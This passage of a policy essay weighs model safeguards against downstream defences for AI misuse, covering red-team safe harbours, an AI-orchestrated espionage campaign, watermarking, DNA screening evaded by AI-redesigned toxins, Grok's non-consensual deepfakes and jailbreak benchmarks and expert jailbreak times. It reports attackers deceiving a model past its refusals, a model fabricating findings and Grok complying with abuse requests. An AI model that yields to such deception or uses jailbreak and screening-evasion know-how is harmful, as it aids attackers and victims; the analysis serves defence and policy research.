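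A company could still argue that the user broke a contract, but some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, which excludes a stranger who copies model output that a customer posted online. Henderson and Lemley expect the DMCA and the CFAA to give the company little help.

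When they wrote, no developer had tried to enforce such terms through damages or a court order, although people had openly broken them. For example, many used open-weight image generators to make fake intimate pictures, which the licences prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney eventually sued the operators of websites that offered to make these pictures, but did so under public law.

The terms still have some use. A company that controls access can close an account without going to court, and with clear terms, users can know in advance what will get them banned. But terms add little to L, the attacker's loss if caught, beyond the loss of the account. They do even less for an open-weight model, whose developer has no account to close. European regulators are also reluctant to accept terms as a substitute for safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026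 under which a provider can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems just by disclaiming high-risk uses that are feasible and foreseeable.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators, rather than companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A ban on evading safeguards would therefore need its own statute. Legislators could copy section 1201 and ban every jailbreak, or punish evasion only when it is part of another crime, such as extortion. The narrower law is easier to justify. It would treat a jailbreak as evidence of planning or a reason for a longer sentence, and would not punish a curious user who makes a chatbot swear.

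#### Protecting researchers

A broad ban would also threaten the people who find weaknesses before criminals do. In 2001, the computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on flaws in music protection after the music industry warned them that they might face legal action under the DMCA. They presented it later that year. Section 1201 of the DMCA has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but these offer little protection to researchers who can't afford to defend themselves in court.

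Companies can also use such laws against competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes lawsuits that some critics considered anti-competitive, involving durable goods. A printer maker and a maker of garage door openers each sued a company that sold compatible products. Both lost on appeal, but the cases took years. A similar law for AI might let developers threaten testers who published embarrassing results.

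The usual suggestion for protecting researchers is a safe harbour, a promise that those who follow certain rules won't be punished. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal one would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. Researchers need both, because either a lawsuit or an account ban can end a project.

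The EU code gives independent outside evaluators limited protection. Signatories promise not to take legal or technical action against them over their tests or publications. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

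Thirty business days gives a company time to repair a hosted model before others can copy the jailbreak. The company can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. But companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a student who finds a flaw on her own may have no protection. SB 53 protects certain employees but not outside researchers. A law against evasion should protect them from the start, because they might otherwise stop reporting weaknesses while criminals kept looking for them.

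### Records, bans and referrals

Anthropic's account of a spying campaign shows how records can help after other safeguards fail. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, reports that the company detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

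Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The attackers had deceived the model about the purpose of the work, so its refusal training didn't stop them. Other safeguards also failed to keep the group out of a small number of its targets. Claude made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret.

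Monitoring eventually exposed the operation. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated its extent, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The victims could then look for intruders in their networks, which they might not otherwise have known to do.

The bans probably did less, since a state can open new accounts or switch to another model. Its hackers are also unlikely to appear in a foreign court, so for this kind of attacker the records were mainly useful for warning victims and showing Anthropic what to look for next time.

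The public account comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and has an interest in presenting its monitoring as effective. Security researchers criticised the company for not publishing the technical traces that would have let other defenders check the account and search their own systems. A duty to report to a regulator would reduce reliance on what a company chooses to publish. Under the EU code, a signatory would have to report a serious breach of this kind within five days. SB 53 would probably not require a report unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or more than 50 people died or were seriously injured.

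#### The privacy of everyone else

To find a few attackers, a company has to process the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, some of whom ask about illnesses, debts or their marriages. Users who fear that somebody will read their questions may stop asking them, and a government could demand records of these conversations to find dissidents.

Wrongly referring a user to the police can do far more damage than wrongly blocking a request. Suppose a service flags 10,000 conversations a month, of which ten involve a serious crime, and human reviewers recognise all ten and correctly clear 99% of the rest. The company would still wrongly refer about 100 conversations, so only about one referral in eleven would be correct. A company should therefore require stronger evidence for a referral than for a warning or a temporary block.

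Keeping records for less time protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If an attacker works for 60 days and the company deletes its records after 30, investigators who start on the last day will have no records of the first 30 days. The EU code tries to limit this conflict. Its examples of monitoring include privacy-preserving logs and analysis of metadata, such as the number and timing of a user's requests, rather than their content. Companies must keep documentation about serious incidents for at least five years, but that rule doesn't require them to keep every customer's conversations that long.

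These measures reduce the intrusion but don't remove it. Metadata can show that an account sends thousands of requests at night, but a person may have to read a few of the requests to tell whether the user is a criminal or a student working to a deadline.

### Marks on AI-made content

A mark on a fake picture can help people respond to misuse that was not prevented. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. This duty has applied to newly released systems since August 2026. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, places or events, must disclose that the content is fake, with some exceptions.

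Article 50 requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The standard can therefore rise as the technology improves. A provider may still comply if its good marks sometimes disappear, but it clearly fails if it uses none.

The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content combines several methods because none is enough on its own. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as a signed note of which system made it. It can hold a lot of detail, but many websites remove it when someone uploads a picture. A watermark is part of the picture itself and usually lasts longer, though heavy editing can damage it. A provider can also keep a fingerprint, or compact description, of its system's output and compare later copies with it.

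If metadata survives in 30% of copies and a watermark in 80%, and their losses are unrelated, at least one of them survives in 86%:

1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the reasoning behind defence in depth. The gain would be smaller if the same edits tended to destroy both.

A surviving mark is good evidence that a picture came from an AI system, but a missing mark is much weaker evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and 70 of those carry a mark. Then 30 of the 930 unmarked pictures, or about 3%, are AI-made. Those 30 may include the most harmful fakes, because people who want to deceive will prefer tools that leave no mark. A platform that treats every unmarked picture as genuine would make it easier for them to deceive others.

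Open-weight generators are the hardest case, since users can alter the software. California's AI Transparency Act tries to address this through licences. As Henderson and Lemley explain, a provider that licenses its system must contractually require licensees to preserve the system's ability to add hidden marks. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The statute itself imposes the licensee's duty to stop, so that duty doesn't depend entirely on whether a court would enforce the contract. But someone still has to find the licensee, who may be anonymous or abroad.

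### Truthful claims about safeguards

Customers can't easily test whether an AI company's safeguards are as strong as it claims, but consumer law can punish the company if they aren't. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In general, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision.

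The FTC has applied this rule to imperfect technical protection. In 2020, the video-call company Zoom settled an FTC complaint that it had promised end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from listening to calls, but had provided a weaker kind. The FTC objected to that difference and didn't have to show that an eavesdropper had exploited it.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and disclosed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*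 (Axios, 2026). The inquiry shows that an agency can demand evidence about safeguards without waiting for a new AI statute, though it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

A rule against deception works best on specific claims. If a company advertises that nobody can jailbreak its model, a single jailbreak proves it wrong. If it reports that its classifier blocked 95% of attacks in a particular test, investigators can ask for the test. But if it promises only to "take safety seriously", investigators have almost nothing to check. Enforcement could therefore encourage companies to publish less and use vaguer language.

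SB 53 counters this by combining a duty to publish with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company that honestly reports a test result isn't punished when an attacker later finds a weakness the test missed. A company would be in a much worse position if it published the favourable result after its own staff had found the weakness.

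## Dividing the work between safeguards, law and wider defences

Each layer suits some jobs better than others. Consumer law can punish a company that lies about its safeguards, for example, but repairing a hospital's software or developing a vaccine takes other measures. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes also differ so much that a division of work that is sensible for one would fail badly for another.

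### What decides the division

Downstream defences act after a model has given its answer. Examples include software patches, checks on people who buy DNA, and rules that make platforms remove images. A rough formula shows when they matter more than safeguards on the model:

harm = N × [q + (1 − q) × m] × w × D

N is the number of would-be attackers. A share q of them can use an equally useful unguarded tool, and a share m of the rest get past the safeguards. Downstream defences fail to stop a share w of the resulting attacks, and each successful attack does damage D.

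Suppose 100 attackers face safeguards that let 10% through, downstream defences stop half of the attacks that reach them, and each successful attack causes $1 million of damage. If no attacker has an unguarded alternative, the total damage is $5 million, and better safeguards could in principle prevent all of it. If 80% of the attackers have one, the damage is $41 million. Perfect safeguards would then reduce it only to $40 million, while halving the share of attacks that get past downstream defences would reduce it to $20.5 million.

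Five features of a risk largely determine these numbers. One is the number and skill of the attackers. Unskilled attackers mostly use whatever service is at hand, so a modest safeguard on that service stops many of them, while skilled attackers can look for a jailbreak or another tool.

A physical step, such as buying ingredients, lowers w because sellers and police can intervene there. More of the protection has to come early for harms that nobody can undo, such as an epidemic, than for harms like lost files, which a company can restore from a backup.

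Safeguards buy time for other defences (the "adaptation buffer"), so how long they have to hold depends on how quickly defenders act. A hosted model can have every kind of safeguard, while a capable open-weight model raises q for everyone.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Very few | Many, from novices to states | Very many, mostly unskilled |
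| Physical step | Several | None | None |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No | Often, at a cost | Rarely, because copies persist |
| Time defenders need | Months to years | Days for a browser, years for old hospital equipment | Hours to weeks for a platform |
| Unguarded alternatives | Uncertain | Open-weight models about five months behind | Open-weight image generators that are good enough |

### Biological weapons

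Model safeguards act at the start of the misuse chain, while an attacker is still learning what to do. How much they help depends on how far a lack of knowledge holds attackers back and how much a model can add to what they know. Rescorla (2026) raises both questions about weapons of mass destruction in general in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*.

Getting the nuclear material is a bigger obstacle to building a nuclear weapon than knowing how to design one. Two physicists with doctorates once designed a plausible bomb from published literature. Many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are easier to get, and the laboratory work is the hard part. Advice on technique might therefore help an attacker, and Rescorla cites evidence that AI models can outperform experts at answering questions about biological laboratory methods. But answering such questions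 falls far short of getting a novice through months of practical work.

A hosted model's classifiers, monitoring and identity checks can deny a novice advice on making a biological weapon. They do little to stop a trained biologist, or anyone who can get enough help from an open-weight model. Other defences have to cover the later stages, when an attacker needs DNA, equipment and a place to work. The Frontier Model Forum suggests licences or security audits for "cloud labs", automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. If an attack still happens, the outcome depends on how quickly doctors recognise the disease and on supplies of vaccines and protective equipment.

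#### How DNA screening works

A scientist who wants a particular gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Before making it, the company can run software that compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software flags the order, staff can check who the customer is and why they want the DNA before deciding whether to fill the order.

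According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, these efforts followed a 2002 demonstration in which scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had developed screening software that gene companies could choose to use.

The software is good at recognising familiar threats. In a test described in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025), NIST sent test sequences to the developers of several tools without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. In most disagreements, a single tool differed from the others, often because its developers defined a dangerous sequence differently.

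#### A flaw and its patch

In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry that AI could redesign a known toxin so that screening software no longer detected it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested the idea on a computer, using variants of the poison ricin, and two large DNA suppliers helped them check whether existing software would detect the variants.

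Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) expanded their study to more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They concluded in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, that current screening tools could not reliably detect such sequences.

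The researchers treated the problem like a newly discovered software flaw. They told the people who could fix it, kept the details confidential, and helped develop and distribute patches before publishing. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the patched software flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences, so it still missed about 3%.

That 3% is not an attacker's chance of success, because the researchers didn't make the proteins and many might not have worked. A later study tested harmless proteins in the laboratory and suggested that current design tools may not be able to produce proteins that both keep their function and differ enough to escape the patched software.

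In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether four patched tools could recognise short pieces of the redesigned sequences. They divided 5,505 variants into about 700,000 pieces. Two tools still worked well on pieces of 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA). Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

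The researchers scored the tools on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On 50-nucleotide pieces, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software matters. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use this software, but they are frank about its limits. It detects dangerous sequences by their resemblance to known ones, so it would fail if AI could design working toxins that hardly resembled anything known. Current design tools seem largely unable to do this. Software that predicts what a sequence does could detect such toxins, but none is ready for use.

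#### The law on screening

Until November 2026, screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was essentially voluntary. On 5 November, the White House issued a national policy that takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

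The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. New machines must generally reject any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The rules don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only those customers still has no duty to screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese digest of *Science* magazine's coverage, reports further objections from American biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy omits benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but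 doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

Partial coverage is a serious weakness, because an attacker can choose the supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen and that those companies catch 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of success:

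1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

If the plan needs three such orders from different suppliers, the chance that all three get through is about 2%. But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can go to one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. This partly conflicts with the openness that lets customers and regulators compare companies.

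A screening law that covered every DNA supplier would help more than secrecy. Major DNA companies, which now compete with firms that avoid the expense of screening, support two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by scientists, technologists and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

An attacker could also order from abroad. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have put forward their own guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want to sell in the United States would have to screen.

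### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack does not require materials that a seller could refuse to ship. Almost everything between the attacker's first request and the victim's loss can happen in software, much of it automatically.

At the capability stage, safeguards can make hosted models refuse to write an attack, and monitoring can detect a campaign in progress. Both work only until open-weight models catch up. Adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission, could shorten that time. Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, warned Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that this transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. The Forum's members lose business to such copies, but the point is correct.

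At the harm stage, the outcome depends on the victim's own defences. Meserole is most worried about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because the reward didn't justify the work. Automation lowers the cost of an attempt (c in the attacker's calculation), so a victim with little to steal becomes worth attacking. These small operators often have old software and nobody on duty at night.

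Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, write and test patches, and sort through thousands of security alerts. They also have to share what they learn, because a warning from one victim can help others prevent a similar attack. After an attack, backups limit the loss, and a provider's records may identify the attacker.

#### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, began with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview. Participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

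Mozilla is the clearest success. Rescorla recounts that the model found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and Mozilla had the staff to deal with them. Anthropic also reported finding previously unknown flaws in every major browser.

Most software has no such team behind it. If the suppliers in the project could repair 1,000 flaws a month (an invented figure), a five-month head start would let them repair half of the 10,000. Attackers with an equally good model could then look for the rest. Rescorla thinks they would probably find many of the same flaws, and open-source maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers using AI tools.

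Some at Mozilla argue that a program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders could eventually remove them all. Rescorla accepts that this may happen one day but expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term.

Rewriting old programs in safer languages could remove whole classes of flaws. Languages such as C let a programmer misuse the computer's memory in ways that Rust largely prevents. Such rewrites used to cost too much, but in 2026 programmers used Anthropic's Fable model to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in Rust in less than two weeks. However, nobody can carefully review that much new code so quickly, and it may contain new mistakes. Rescorla would spend public money first on critical systems, such as hospitals and power grids, and on widely used open-source software that no large company maintains.

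### Sexual deepfakes

Most people who make sexual deepfakes need only a service that will generate them, not any skill of their own. The victims may be children, or adults who did not consent. The harm begins when other people see an image, and removing it later does not make them forget it.

A hosted service can prevent much of this at the capability stage. Software that detects nudity already exists, so Rescorla thinks providers can probably keep a model from producing most explicit images. Allowing only some of them is much harder, because no program can determine from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, or reliably distinguish someone just under 18 from someone just over.

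A strict rule is therefore easier to enforce than a subtle one. It also does less harm to society than a strict rule in biology would, because the users it blocks lose explicit pictures rather than medical research.

Social networks control the next stage, distribution. They commonly detect child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which doesn't catch newly generated images. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal limits how far an image spreads, but the victim has to find it first.

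#### Grok in early 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok did not effectively restrict explicit images and published the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

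On 9 January 2026, the company limited image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. This made offenders easier to identify but still let subscribers make the images. Five days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal.

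By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general opened one two days later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The British government also brought into force a law that Parliament had already passed, making it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent.

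The pressure worked in part. Grok's public account produced fewer such images, and Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks. But after X announced the new limits, Reuters reporters asked the chatbot directly for sexualised pictures of themselves and colleagues, often stating that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round of tests in January and with 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same kind of request, so the failure was technically avoidable.

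Regulators could act against Grok within weeks because they knew which company ran it. They have less power over someone with an open-weight image generator at home, and offenders can also move between websites. Mr. Deepfakes, a site devoted to fake pornography, closed in 2025 after press coverage and the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Rescorla cites research indicating that total activity didn't fall, because users went elsewhere. Many of Grok's users may have been less committed than people who had sought out a specialised site, since the tool was already in an app they used every day.

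The police must deal with the remaining offenders, and may need more staff to do so. *Deployment safety*, an earlier article from the Centre for Future Generations, makes this argument about AI misuse in general. If AI lets many more people commit a crime, a police force of the same size will catch a smaller share of them. The article also suggests making developers liable for harmful outputs, which would give them a financial reason to add safeguards before a scandal.

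### Models or downstream defences

Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on AI capabilities to become more necessary as models improve. They accept that these restrictions hinder honest users, so they reserve them for cases where the possible harm is high, other defences are insufficient and a well-targeted measure is available. More kinds of misuse could meet these conditions as models become more powerful, because attackers could do more damage and overwhelm defences that worked against weaker tools.

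Rescorla argues that nobody can practically prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI, because capable open-weight models are already in circulation. Policy should therefore concentrate on the effects of misuse, with different measures for each domain.

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly conclude, by a different argument, that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Whether a text does harm depends on how someone uses it, and a model usually lacks that information. The danger in a phishing email, for example, is in the link or the false sender. A mail filter can check these, but the model may never receive them.

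The two arguments against relying on models have different weak points. Rescorla's depends on q, the share of attackers with an equally good unguarded tool, and is weaker where that share is small. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if open-weight models didn't exist. But it applies poorly to content that is dangerous or illegal whatever the purpose, such as sexual images of children, and identity checks can supply some of the context that models lack.

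The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Anderljung and Hazell want defences at every stage of the chain. Rescorla considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and recommends that mainstream AI services restrict explicit images.

**Biological weapons.** Anderljung and Hazell are right if lack of knowledge stops most would-be attackers and open-weight models can't supply that knowledge. Researchers could test this by giving novices the same harmless laboratory tasks with a guarded model, an unrestricted leading model, an open-weight model or only a search engine. If the open-weight group did as well as the unrestricted group, safeguards on hosted models would add little, and Rescorla would be right that the defence has to be physical.

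Weakening model safeguards while the question is unsettled would be unwise, because the harm is irreversible and DNA screening still has large gaps. Extending screening is worthwhile whoever is right. Gronvall's proposal to spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness is also worthwhile, and would help in a natural pandemic too.

The case for relying on downstream defences is stronger for cyberattacks, because open-weight models catch up with the newest models in months and patching a flaw protects against every attacker, whichever model they use. Safeguards on the newest models are still worth having, provided that defenders use those months to prepare. It would make sense to rely more on safeguards if the lag grew to several years. If it shrank to a few weeks, safeguards would give defenders little extra time, and the money for safeguards against hacking would do more good if it went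 to overstretched software maintainers and small hospitals.

**Sexual deepfakes.** The service that generates the image should have most of the responsibility for prevention as long as most offenders are casual users of mainstream apps. The context argument is right that a model can't verify consent, but a provider doesn't need to verify it if its model refuses to sexualise any photograph of a real person. If most offenders learned to run image generators on their own computers, safeguards on hosted services would affect few of them, and victims would depend on quick removal by platforms and on the police.

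## Measuring what a partial safeguard achieves

Anyone dividing a budget between model safeguards, DNA screening and the police needs to know roughly what each one achieves. For a safeguard, that means how much harm it prevents, which attackers it stops and how long it keeps working. Developers more often publish an attack success rate, the percentage of jailbreak attempts that get a forbidden answer, but that figure isn't enough to estimate these things.

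### Fifty attackers a year

Suppose 50 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Each has a 1% chance of success with an unguarded model's help and a 0.2% chance with other tools. We would expect 0.5 successful attacks a year with the model and 0.1 without it, so the model adds 0.4 a year, or two every five years.

A safeguard that keeps 80% of these people from getting the model's help cuts the added attacks to 0.08 a year. The other 0.1 attacks a year remain, since a safeguard on the model can't affect attacks that don't need the model.

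Now suppose somebody publishes a bypass that all 50 people can use. Until the company repairs it, the safeguard stops nobody. If the repair takes 30 days, the number of attacks the model adds that year is

0.4 × 30/365 + 0.08 × 335/365 ≈ 0.11

If the company never repairs the safeguard, the model goes back to adding 0.4 attacks a year, the same as with no safeguard. If the company repairs it within a month, the safeguard keeps about 92% of its benefit for the year, even though every attacker could get past it before the repair.

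When bypasses appear often, the speed of repair can matter more than the strength of the safeguard:

| Public bypasses a year | Days to repair each | Attackers stopped the rest of the time | Attacks added a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 80% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 30 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 30 | 90% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 7 | 80% | 0.10 |

With four bypasses a year, a company gains more by cutting the repair time from a month to a week than by halving the number of people who get through at other times.

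The arithmetic assumes an attack takes a day. A real project may take months, and an attacker who loses the model's help after 30 days may get stuck. But he keeps any answers he has saved, so fixing the bypass doesn't undo everything he gained from it.

### Success rates

An attack success rate is easy to measure, and it allows a fair comparison when testers use the same attacks on every model. In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a large test of this kind, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues). The testers put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, 24 in each of 11 categories, such as violent crime and defamation. They then repeated the requests using 11 known jailbreaks, and an automated judge decided which answers were unsafe.

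The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. This increase of 7.57 percentage points is the best summary of the jailbreaks' effect, because the models answered some harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

The average hides large differences between subjects. Unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The most effective type of jailbreak produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and the least effective 12.0%. A real attacker would choose the best jailbreak they could find, so the average across all of them understates what an attacker could do.

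Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, they may have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. A model that recognises a jailbreak has a working safeguard, but a model that can't understand the altered request could become easier to attack as it improves.

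The judge also made many mistakes. In a sample of 859 answers labelled by people, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. On the whole benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of answers under attack. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers there, because at the sample's rate it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every one had been safe. Researchers therefore can't use the sample to correct the headline figures, which Maple and colleagues warn against treating as precise.

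Comparing studies is even harder because researchers disagree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only an answer that fulfills the harmful request. An earlier MLCommons benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points, but the fall to 7.57 doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, requests, jailbreaks and judge had all changed.

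A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports results for different numbers of attempts. If the attacker gets five, the model passes only if it withstands all five. In OpenAI's separate tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with five of them would succeed at least once 36% of the time against Astra and 93% against Sol.

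### How long an expert needs

AISI, the British government's testing institute, measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This time reflects the difficulty an attacker faces more closely than a success rate does, and it complements FAR.AI's dollar estimates.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older model's biology safeguards, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. That is a large improvement, but the institute had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

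Progress was uneven across subjects and companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's work on safeguards, reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biology but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies also found that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took about five hours.

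AISI's results from 2026 concern hacking:

| Result published | Model | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Older of two unnamed models | Biology | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Newer of two unnamed models | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

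According to The Decoder, the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI worked to fix the ones reported before launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

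These times don't form a clean trend, because the subjects, models and testing conditions differ. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". AISI's testers also had help that criminals lack. On GPT-5.6, they could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and immediately see how its classifiers had labelled each request. In earlier work on biology, OpenAI let them switch off some protections to study the others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

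Expert time also measures only the work of finding a jailbreak the first time, which others don't have to repeat once someone publishes it. Automation weakens the measure further. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, finding the next jailbreak may take computing time but little expert time.

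Testers need to measure safeguards directly because a model's general capability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. The effort companies put into their defences seems to matter much more.

### What the attacker gets

A jailbroken model may give an answer that is vague, wrong or too technical for the person asking. AISI warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

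Testers can check part of this by comparing a jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.6 Sol with CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. After an automated search that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, it took the best universal jailbreak it had found and tested it under several conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
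| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before repairs | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after repairs | 0% |

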